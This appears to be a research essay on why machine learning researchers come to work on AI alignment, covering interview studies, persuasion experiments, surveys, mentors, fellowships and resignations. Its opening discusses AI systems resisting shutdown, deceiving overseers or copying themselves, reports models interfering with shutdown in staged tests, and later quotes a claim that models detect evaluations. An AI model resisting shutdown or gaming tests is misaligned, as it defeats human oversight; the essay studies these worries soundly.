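The most common objections were that designers would not build a system with such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would watch over it. The reply to the first is that nobody has to build the incentive in; the coffee robot's designers, for example, rewarded only coffee. Gates answered the second by saying that a system able to reason as well as a person could foresee an attempt to stop it, and might deceive its overseers or copy itself to other computers. An essay on The Roots of Progress, a site about technological progress, argues against being too concerned about power-seeking AI but still treats "we can simply shut it down" as one of the weaker objections. A related objection is still common enough that *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026)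 reconstructs it as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", one of three arguments that philosophers have seldom examined closely.

Designers may be able to remove the robot's incentive to disable its off switch, however. Suppose the robot assigns an 80 percent chance to its owner wanting coffee, which would make delivering it worth 1, and a 20 percent chance to the owner not wanting it, which would make delivering it worth −3. If the robot disables its switch and delivers the coffee, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner presses it only when the coffee is unwelcome, the expected value is 0.8, so the uncertain robot does better by letting its owner decide. Gates mentioned that alignment researchers were working on this kind of uncertainty, so a person can accept the argument and still think the problem has a solution.

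Sceptics have most reason to attack the first premise, that the system has a goal at all. Grace (2022) gives three reasons to expect one in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*: systems that pursue goals are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some tendency to pursue goals may develop a stronger one. But people have goals too, and most people can be talked out of a plan and do not seize everything that might help with it. Gates conceded in June 2022 that no existing system resisted shutdown, because none could reason well enough. Researchers have since seen language models interfere with shutdown in staged tests, so an interviewer today could offer examples that Gates lacked.

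### Ninety-seven conversations before ChatGPT

Gates held the interviews in February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's public archive, 92 of the 97 researchers were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. The first email to the main group did not mention risks from advanced AI, so people who were already worried had no special reason to accept. The average age of the group was about 31, and 38 of its members were doctoral students, who have less to give up by changing topic than professors do.

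Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI and about the world in 50 years, which most interviewees had never considered. Gates then asked when AGI might arrive and presented the two arguments in turn, answering objections and pressing people on their replies. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 of the conversations, Gates compares them to therapy, because the relationship affects how open people are, separately from the quality of the arguments. Gates also thinks it helped to be friendly and to have a Stanford post. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the arguments and a skilled, likeable advocate.

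At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid. Only 95 gave any answer, so at least 18 must have said both. Thirty of the 55 had not heard of AI alignment before, so for many researchers one conversation was enough to make an unfamiliar argument seem valid. Researchers were less willing to accept the argument about shutdown, and Gates thought this was partly because it implied that AI might be very dangerous.

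Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. The table gives their answers, along with the answers to two questions from the interviews. The last column shows what the share would be if everyone who did not answer had said no.

| | Answered | Said yes | Share of those who answered | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind about something during the interview | 58 | 24 | 41% | 25% |
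| Potentially interested in alignment research | 55 | 13 | 24% | 13% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs, 5 to 6 months later | 82 | 42 | 51% | 43% |
| New actions at work, 5 to 6 months later | 82 | 12 | 15% | 12% |

Effects on beliefs were three and a half times as common as effects on work. None of the 12 people who did something new had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, though some may not have been asked, since only 55 people answered that question. The result may also be a coincidence. If interest had nothing to do with later action, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance that none of the 13 interested researchers were among the 12. Even so, the result gives field-builders little reason to treat a polite expression of interest as a sign that someone will act.

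The follow-up questions were yes-or-no, so the answers give little detail about what changed. Some interviewees mentioned projects and decisions in comments, but a new action could also have been a conversation with a colleague rather than a lasting change of topic. A researcher who left the conversation more sceptical could also truthfully report a lasting effect on their beliefs. Interviewees were replying to the person who had tried to persuade them, which may have made their answers more generous.

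The study also had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't talked with Gates. Several striking AI systems appeared in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, including Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play video games, chat and control a robot arm. These systems may have changed the minds of some researchers whom the arguments had not persuaded. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and some interviewees mentioned it. The invasion may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

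Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who carried out the analysis, gave two main warnings about the interview results. Gates did not ask everyone every question. To avoid frustrating people, Gates was less likely to ask about interest in alignment research if someone had dismissed AGI or the arguments, and tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved whether they had changed their mind. Both percentages are therefore too high for the whole group, so the last column of the table is important.

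The other reason for caution is how the team tagged the conversations to turn them into numbers. One person, who had not conducted the interviews, did most of the tagging, and Gates made occasional corrections without checking every tag. The taggers also knew what the study was about. Choices about how to classify people's answers and backgrounds can change the results considerably. Fewer than half of the interviewees in deep learning, the study of large neural networks, accepted the first argument when the analysts sorted people by how they described their own work, but 65 percent did when the analysts used their websites and Google Scholar profiles instead.

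### Why belief in AGI comes first

Both arguments are about what highly intelligent systems would do if they were built, so a researcher could accept them and still believe that nobody will ever build one. But interviewees who accepted the arguments were quite likely to expect AGI eventually. Many others expected AGI but thought the arguments were wrong.

This fits the earlier formula for the value of switching. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible sets p, the chance of dangerous AI in time to matter, to zero. The value of switching is then −C, the loss from moving, however terrible the harm would be. They also have little reason to consider carefully whether a machine they believe can't exist would resist shutdown, and may reject the argument without examining it.

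Interviewees who expected AGI sooner were also more interested in doing alignment research. Selection could explain part of this, since Gates often didn't ask people who thought AGI would never come about their interest. But the conversations suggest that expectations about AGI can change. Thirty researchers said at some point that AGI would not happen, and nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates checked four of these nine conversations, and in all four the researcher gave the estimate after the denial. The researchers may have changed their minds as they talked, or they may have been humouring an interviewer who kept asking.

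The most common reason interviewees gave for rejecting AGI was that they could not see it coming from current progress. That reason became harder to defend after ChatGPT, so the same two arguments might persuade more researchers today. But the surveys of AI authors give some reason to doubt this, because respondents' fear of an extremely bad outcome did not grow when their timelines shortened.

### What university rank and citations have to do with it

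Gates's data suggest that risk arguments don't appeal mainly to researchers whose own work is going badly. Interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the two arguments. The rank correlation among 67 people was −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. It is negative because the best university has rank 1. Researchers who rejected the arguments also had a lower average h-index, a measure of influence in which a score of 20 means that a researcher has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

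The correlation with university rank has a p-value of 0.002, which means that if no relationship existed, one this strong would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries. But Gates looked through dozens of graphs and correlations, and some will look impressive by chance. Under the strictest common correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, this result would remain significant with up to 27 comparisons. A weaker correlation, between university rank and the belief that AGI will happen, would remain significant with only two. The pattern is suggestive, but a second study would need to replicate it before anyone relied on it.

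Even if the pattern is real, the fact that better researchers accept the arguments does not show that the arguments are correct. Well-known universities may expose people to AI safety earlier. Interviewees who already knew of it were slightly more sympathetic, and Stanford and Berkeley both have AI safety research centres. Highly cited researchers may also be more comfortable endorsing an unusual view. Acceptance also does not translate into a plan to switch, since interest in alignment research did not vary with h-index. Gates concluded that people asked about their interest were mostly considering whether their research left room for a related project.

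### A randomised test with four readings

Severin Field, a researcher who has studied expert opinion on AI risk, tested arguments in a way that removes the interviewer. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, software assigned each participant at random to one of four short texts:

- *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Russell summarises the worry about alignment
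- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of how AI might develop in the near future
- an article from the magazine *WIRED* about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline

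Before and after the reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Three were about how much to worry: that AGI is too far away to worry about, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. Four were about the technology: whether existing methods can produce AGI, whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and whether advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The other two were about whether AIs might have welfare that matters and whether safety work wastes time.

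Participants agreed slightly less that people overstate the risks and slightly more that researchers should worry about them, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts had similar effects, even though one was a dramatic story about superhuman AI and another was an ordinary news article. Readers rated Russell's text most favourably, but it did not change their answers significantly more than the others did.

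The sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Of the 111 people who took part, 87 continued past the reading. Field reports the shifts in charts and does not give the size of each group, but an even split would put about 22 people in each. If answers before and after the reading were strongly correlated (0.8), a comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more. Before the reading, academics scored 1.7 points higher than safety researchers on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. The study would probably have detected the effect of a text that closed half of that gap, but it could easily have missed one that closed a fifth of it.

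Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Respondents who knew less about safety concepts were less worried, and 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same correlations. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, Russell's clear explanation should have made some visible difference in the experiment, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Some readers also had specific objections, including one who complained that the author had extended a trend from a few data points, which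 "anyone with a scientific brain" knows not to do.

As far as anyone has measured, the choice of text affects whether researchers enjoy the case for AI risk more than whether they accept it. In the 2022 pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers, and their favourite was a series by one of them, Jacob Steinhardt, on how AI systems change in kind as they grow. They least liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about existential risk from power-seeking AI, and several complained that it was speculative and wanted empirical evidence. The study recorded how much they liked and agreed with each piece, but did not test whether their beliefs changed. One reader of the results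 noticed that some of the popular introductions said less about extinction, so researchers may have preferred them because agreeing with them required less change in their views.

Much longer exposure to the arguments can also fail to bring people's views closer. In April and May 2023, eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who thought it a serious danger spent eight weeks reading and debating. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. Nine of the sceptics were skilled general forecasters and only two were specialists, so the result may not predict how machine learning researchers would react. But it does suggest that if an hour with Gates failed to persuade people, the reason was not simply that they needed more time to follow the reasoning.

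### What has changed since ChatGPT

Researchers interviewed more recently take AI risk seriously without anyone having to introduce it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If AI systems can design better AI systems, which then design better ones, progress might become too fast for humans to control. Many of the resulting worries were about companies or governments secretly gaining too much power, which could happen even if no AI resisted shutdown.

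These interviews recorded what researchers already thought, and most participants had probably considered the subject before. The interviewers chose seven people because they had published on topics such as self-improving AI, and found ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part. Twenty of those 25 were concerned, but this sample cannot show that concern has become that common in the profession.

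A much larger survey than Field's suggests that few AI researchers see existential risk as their main worry. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent gave priority to existential risks when asked to name what most worried them about AI. This is compatible with the 77 percent of Field's respondents who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can easily agree with a statement someone else has written, while an open question makes them choose among all their worries. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2023 survey of AI researchers. Most respondents called Russell's problem important but no more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 57 percent thought it was harder. A researcher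 may take that difficulty as a reason to leave the problem to others.

The newest before-and-after study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed members of the public at a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superhuman AI. After the talk and a conversation about its arguments, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median probability of 70 percent that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. That is far higher than the 5 percent median for extremely bad outcomes among AI authors in 2023, but the questions differ, and people who choose to attend such a talk may already be unusually worried. Machine learning researchers also have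 careers at stake, unlike members of the public, who can accept the conclusion without having to change jobs.

The closest successor to Gates's interviews was the outreach programme run by Arkose, a nonprofit Gates founded. Arkose held calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96 percent of participants had only one. Arkose's callers explained the risks, then discussed research topics, funding and jobs that suited each participant. Arkose judged that 46 percent of the participants who came through cold emails had known nothing about AI safety beforehand. But only 2.3 percent of the people it emailed responded, so participants were far more willing to listen than a typical researcher.

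About half of the participants gave feedback straight after the call, and 78 percent of these said that it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* gives a more informative breakdown from an earlier stage, when 86 participants estimated how much difference the call would make. Fifty-three expected to be up to three months ahead, 12 expected to gain between three months and a year, and three reported a significant change of trajectory. People who say that a call brought their involvement forward by three months imply that they would have become involved anyway. Only the three who reported a change of trajectory, or 3.5 percent, clearly credited the call with a new direction, and they were predicting their own behaviour straight after it. Any call could also include advice about grants and jobs, so even these three may not have been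 responding to the arguments.

Arguments about AI risk thus change what researchers believe far more often than what they work on, at least over the months that studies have covered. Bengio's delay suggests that a longer follow-up might find more changes in work. A survey six months after he read Russell in 2019 would have found that his beliefs had changed but his work had not. Gates's follow-up ended before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the researchers who reported lasting changes in their beliefs but no new actions at work may have acted later, as Bengio did, once new systems made the danger seem close.

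## What part do colleagues, mentors and communities play?

Gates's interviewees heard the case for AI risk from a friendly stranger, then went back to colleagues who mostly worked on other things. Many people in alignment instead met others who took the risk seriously and kept seeing them for months or years. They now credit those people with much of their change of direction.

### What other people provide

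Someone who already worries about AI may not know that the alignment field exists. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important to make sure it went well. He had no idea anyone was working on this until he met the AI safety community at Harvard, according to his account, one of nine that Asya Bergal published in early 2026. Experienced researchers can be unaware of the field too. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, only 39 percent of the machine learning researchers Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. In a comment on that analysis, a former employee of the nonprofit AI Safety Support recalls that somewhere between 20 and 70 percent of the people who answered its 2021 survey wanted help that already existed.

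Other people can also match a newcomer to a project. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students, and at one of the students' retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris, the head of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Kaufman then applied to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors, spent it at Redwood, and still works there. He thinks he probably wouldn't have his current job without that conversation. Beginners cannot easily learn from published papers which teams have room for another person. Established researchers need to find an alignment question that makes use of their years of work on something else. To help them, Arkose kept a list of 41 safety experts and introduced its callers to those with matching research interests.

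The good opinion of friends and admired colleagues also influences researchers. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, says that students in the Harvard group pressed him to apply for programmes and that it "really felt like they believed in me". Hobbhahn looked up to people who thought safety was important, and they nudged him towards it. Established researchers can feel this kind of influence too, as Schulman said he left OpenAI partly to be near people who cared about the same topics.

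Respected people can make a concern socially acceptable by saying publicly that they share it. The best documented case is the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed.

Bergal admits to cherry-picking the accounts, and most describe people who came to AI safety as students. The accounts show that each kind of influence exists, but not how common it is.

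### What 329 people named as their main influences

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey is the largest attempt to measure these influences. It covered 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. In one part, respondents named the four things that had mattered most to their current career path. They had no list to choose from, so they could include a partner or their own curiosity as well as organisations. Staff then sorted the answers into groups.

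| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded | about 197 | 60% |
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of concern about AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
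| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Many of the university groups belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Others dealt with AI safety directly.

The 60 percent figure is the share of people who named at least one funded programme, so it doesn't show that programmes were the main influence. If everyone gave four answers, and each answer independently had a one-in-five chance of being a funded programme, about 59 percent of people (1 − 0.8⁴) would name at least one. The result is therefore compatible with four-fifths of the answers being something else, such as a book or a friend.

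Bergal acknowledges other weaknesses in the survey. The funder ran it, which may have prompted respondents to think of the funder's own programmes. It recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

The bigger problem for explaining why machine learning researchers switch is that many respondents were never machine learning researchers. Respondents included policy staff, people who run training programmes, promising students and employees of AI companies, and the published table does not separate these groups. The high figure for university groups probably comes mostly from people who were choosing a first career. MATS and the bootcamps, which teach technical research, may look weak partly because they were new. MATS ran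 its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so few people could have named it. The survey also had no comparison group of people who went elsewhere.

### How Neel Nanda ended up in interpretability

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account Bergal collected. As an undergraduate at Cambridge, he was fairly sure he would go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". The table groups the influences he lists by the role each seems to have played.

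| Influence | What it changed | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, read at 14 | Led him to LessWrong and effective altruism, and made him curious about both | Enabling condition |
| ESPR, a summer programme, at 17 or 18 | Gave him ideas about ambition and friends in these communities | Enabling condition |
| Cambridge's effective altruism group | Made him wonder whether he should do something about it in his career | Trigger |
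| A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year | Persuaded him to gather information before deciding, and put him in touch with people in the field | Enabling condition |
| The pandemic in 2020 | Made a master's degree unappealing | Enabling condition |
| Three AI safety internships in a year | Convinced him that something big was happening, that he could help, and that real jobs existed | Motive and enabling condition |
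| A job at Anthropic with Chris Olah as mentor | Gave him a post and work that suited him | Enabling condition, then a motive for staying |

Other people often help create the conditions that enable a switch. Nanda already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to but had lacked the initiative to contact them, so the adviser's encouragement may have mattered more than the names. He also learned more from watching the work than from hearing about it. He considers his theoretical research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute fairly useless in terms of impact, but at DeepMind he gained real skills and began to see safety as a career. Even so, he nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street before choosing the internships.

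Nanda's motive is harder to date than the rest of his story. He says that he thought a lot more about AI safety during the internships and developed a visceral sense of its importance, but he doesn't name an argument that convinced him or say when he became convinced. If he formed his main motive only after starting the work, then the people around him and his circumstances led him to try alignment, and he became convinced later. A survey in 2026 might record only that conviction as his reason.

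His account describes entering the field early rather than switching mid-career. He gave up a finance job he had not started and a degree he no longer wanted, so C, the cost of moving in the earlier formula for the value of switching, was small. A professor with doctoral students cannot spend a year on three internships to find out whether the work suits them.

### Supervisors and their students' topics

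A doctoral student has much less freedom than Nanda had that year. The supervisor often pays the student from a grant for a particular project, helps write the papers, and later provides the reference the student needs for the next job. As alignment grew more popular after 2020, some professors told students who wanted to work on it that it was a waste of time. A student in that position can look for outside money, do the work in the evenings, find another supervisor, or give up the idea. Students may face the same choice even when the supervisor forbids nothing, simply because the supervisor doesn't know the literature and can't judge whether an alignment project is any good.

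If a professor with five students redirects the whole research group to alignment, six people begin to publish on it because of one person's decision. Some of the students may have strong views about AI risk, and others may just want to finish a doctorate with a good adviser. Paper counts don't distinguish between these motives, so the growth in safety papers may not reflect hundreds of independent changes of mind.

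Mentors on fellowships have similar power. Ryan Kidd, who directs the MATS fellowship, says mentors rather than his staff decide which applicants to accept. A newcomer therefore has to interest someone who already works on alignment, and usually starts with that person's questions.

### Speaking up before 2023

David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canada's parliament that human extinction was a taboo subject for most of his time in AI, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that when he began a master's degree at Montreal in 2013, he already thought AI might wipe out humanity, but kept quiet because he didn't know how people would react. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after AI became superhuman, Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at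 him as if he were crazy.

Bengio was one of Krueger's supervisors. After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Bengio went on the radio to play down its concerns and shared the broadcast on their group's mailing list. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. They also argued in person around that time, and Bengio objected that whales have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Krueger recalls that over the next few years people openly mocked him and accused him of fear-mongering.

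Bengio had been debating the danger with a student years before he read Russell's draft in 2019. According to the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, he soon moved from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing, something that a few people should probably study. He still held roughly that position in 2019. The student's persistence may therefore have helped change Bengio's opinion, as Russell did later, but neither of them changed what he worked on.

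By 2016 the hostility had eased. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference gave the topic some legitimacy. At conferences, Krueger would tell strangers he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were being polite to him the way people are polite to a member of a cult.

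This is one person's account, and Krueger has campaigned on this issue for over a decade. Some of the reaction to him may have been to phrases like "eat the earth". His career also survived, since he is now a professor in the city where he began. But even exaggerated fear can keep people silent, and those who did lose a job or a reference over the subject are less likely to have written a memoir about it.

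### What a list of respected names can do

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, with more than 350 signatories. The 22-word statement, which Krueger had proposed, calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern, meaning that people would know this and know that others knew it too.

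Many people can share a worry without knowing that others do. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". He called the statement on extinction risk a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

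A few signatures could lead researchers to voice worries they already have. In a hypothetical department, ten researchers are all worried about AI, but each will say so only after a certain number of respected people have. The boldest needs two, the next needs three, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs eleven. Nobody speaks, so each concludes that the other nine are not worried. Then two famous researchers sign a public statement. The boldest now speaks, which makes three, so the next speaks too. Eventually all ten do, though none of them has changed their mind about AI.

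The chain is fragile, because it would have stopped after one person if the second boldest had needed four people instead of three. The organisers improved their chances by starting with famous names and collecting many of them. Roose reports that they first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. An earlier letter, in March 2023, had asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models and attracted over 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading companies. To sign that letter, an OpenAI engineer would have had to oppose the company's plans, but an engineer signing the May statement could point to the chief executive's name on the list.

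A smaller loss of reputation can also affect the decision to switch, because reputation is part of C. With the numbers used earlier, a researcher who puts p, the chance of dangerous AI in time to matter, at 20 percent expects 4 years' worth of benefit from switching. If C is 5, including 2 for lost reputation, V is −1 and the researcher stays. If having respected colleagues in the field means the researcher loses no reputation, V becomes +1. A researcher who puts p at 5 percent would go from −4 to −2 and still stay. So respectability should mainly move people who were already close to switching.

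No study has isolated the statement's effect. It came about ten weeks after GPT-4 and a month after Hinton left Google, and any of these events could have made the subject easier to raise. The October 2023 survey of AI authors suggests that the statement did not make the profession more afraid, because respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a lower average probability than in 2022. This fits the idea that the statement changed what people were willing to say more than what they believed. Voicing concern is also not the same as working on the problem, and several of the most prominent signatories went on running companies that build ever more capable AI.

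### Workshops and fellowships

FAR.AI, a nonprofit, has held alignment workshops since the months after ChatGPT's release, giving established researchers one place to meet people in the field. *AI in 2025*, a talk from one of these workshops, reports over 300 attendees, the most so far. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports more than 200 researchers, policymakers and people from industry at the March event. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer named Lim was surprised by how willing people were to talk regardless of seniority. Lim thinks the organisers' selectiveness helped, because everyone had already passed a certain bar. The attendance figures show that researchers are interested in alignment, but not whether any of them changed topic afterwards.

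Arkose came closer to measuring results among experienced researchers. About 41 percent of all participants said a call had sped up their involvement, with those who gave no feedback counted in the total. After their calls, 114 of the 311 set goals and agreed to a later check-in. Arkose sent another questionnaire after six months, and Gates reports that people had taken various concrete actions by then. But Arkose considered it a great outcome to bring a professor's involvement forward by one to three months. It closed in 2025 because it couldn't find funding.

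MATS has more data, though about more junior people. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 of its alumni answered a survey that included a question about how the fellowship had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

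MATS concludes from these answers that alumni credit connections and credentials more than skills, although skills were the most common single answer. Connections and references were mentioned 45 times in total, but some people may have named both. Read cautiously, the answers suggest that the fellowship provides training and social capital about equally. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

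In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded, 46 percent of the total. Of these, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines a weak answer with a fairly strong one. Some alumni had founded organisations, and MATS quotes Hobbhahn's view that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. At MATS he had time to develop a research plan and found people to start the organisation with. But he had been preparing for safety work since his first week of university, so the fellowship's best-known success shows that it affected what he did within the field, not whether he entered it.

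### Do people seek out company that already agrees with them?

Hobbhahn's case suggests another explanation for what alumni and group members report. People who already want to work on alignment may seek out others who do, join their groups, and later credit the groups with a decision they would have made anyway. Jamie Bernardi, who ran a popular introductory course on AI safety, conceded that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

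There is good evidence that some people are drawn to alignment work before they join its communities. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26 percent of the roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 programme had applied before, so they had wanted to do alignment work for some time. Kaufman feared superintelligence long before he met anyone at Harvard, and Nadeau was likewise already convinced that human-level AI was coming.

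However, someone who is already willing to do alignment research unpaid may still have no mentor or project and not know whom to ask. A fellowship that provides a mentor, a project and contacts can be the reason this person switches, even if it doesn't change their beliefs. Kaufman says that without the Harvard group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Communities seem to have led people like him to make a career of something they already worried about. Nanda, who was headed for finance, is a better example of someone whose interest came partly from other people.

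Measuring how often either happens would require a comparison with similar people who lacked those colleagues, mentors or communities. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published such a comparison. But most programmes reject far more applicants than they admit and keep the applicants' scores, so they could compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it.

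Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who gets at least 80. Applicants with 79 and 81 are probably about equally able and keen, since a different reviewer could easily have reversed their order. If 70 percent of those just above the line work on AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 50 percent of those just below, the programme probably accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. If the figures are 70 and 68 percent, nearly all the admitted applicants who entered the field would have done so anyway, though the programme could still advertise the same 70 percent success rate.

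The main difficulty is small samples. With 20 people on each side of the cutoff, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 points or more about a quarter of the time, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Kidd's concern is instead that MATS exists mainly to get talented people into the field faster. Thomas-Walters replies that researchers could compare how long each group took to find a first job. Other critics argue that a few exceptional fellows produce most of the benefit, and that none of them would be near the cutoff. But exceptional applicants are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so a programme may matter most to people who barely got in.

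We would still learn little from such a study about established researchers, who rarely apply to fellowships. Gates's project comes closest to a test on them, because its main group of interviewees had not sought out people who worried about AI. Few of them later reported doing something new at work, but each had had only one conversation, whereas a colleague who works on alignment is there every day. A better test would be to find departments where one professor switched to alignment, and check whether that professor's colleagues then switched more often than similar researchers elsewhere.

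## Does unease about capabilities work push researchers toward safety?

Researchers may be pushed out of their present work, for example by the fear that it makes a catastrophe more likely, or pulled toward alignment in particular, for example by a research question they feel able to answer. Some start from a push, feeling that they can't go on with the work they have. Nanda was pulled, because he found work in alignment that he preferred to a career in finance. Schulman's stated reasons for leaving OpenAI were also pulls, because he listed what he hoped to find at Anthropic.

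Unease about capabilities work may not be enough to lead a researcher into alignment. Suppose an engineer, Dana, scores four careers out of ten: 8 for her present job, which is making language models faster, 7 for medical AI, 6 for public advocacy and 5 for alignment research. She then comes to believe that faster models are dangerous, and the score of her present job falls to 3 while the others stay the same. She resigns and goes into medical AI, which now has the highest score. She would choose alignment only if something, such as a mentor or a promising idea, raised its score above 7. In the earlier formula, her unease lowers C, which is what she gives up by switching, but she gives up just as little by moving to medical AI.

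### Three departures from Anthropic

Three people who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 have published their reasons. The best known is Jacob Coxon, whose resignation that September drew a lot of public attention to AI risk. He had spent three years doing capabilities research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first".

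His unease was mostly about what he expected to happen. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, but he thought that any company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The combination of this pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor led him to resign. He said that models can now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes his worry more credible. He still has shares in OpenAI, but public alarm about AI would hardly raise their value.

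Coxon chose advocacy over alignment work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he said he was leaving the industry altogether. He told *Time* that, like the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", he hoped to explain to the public what the next few years might bring.

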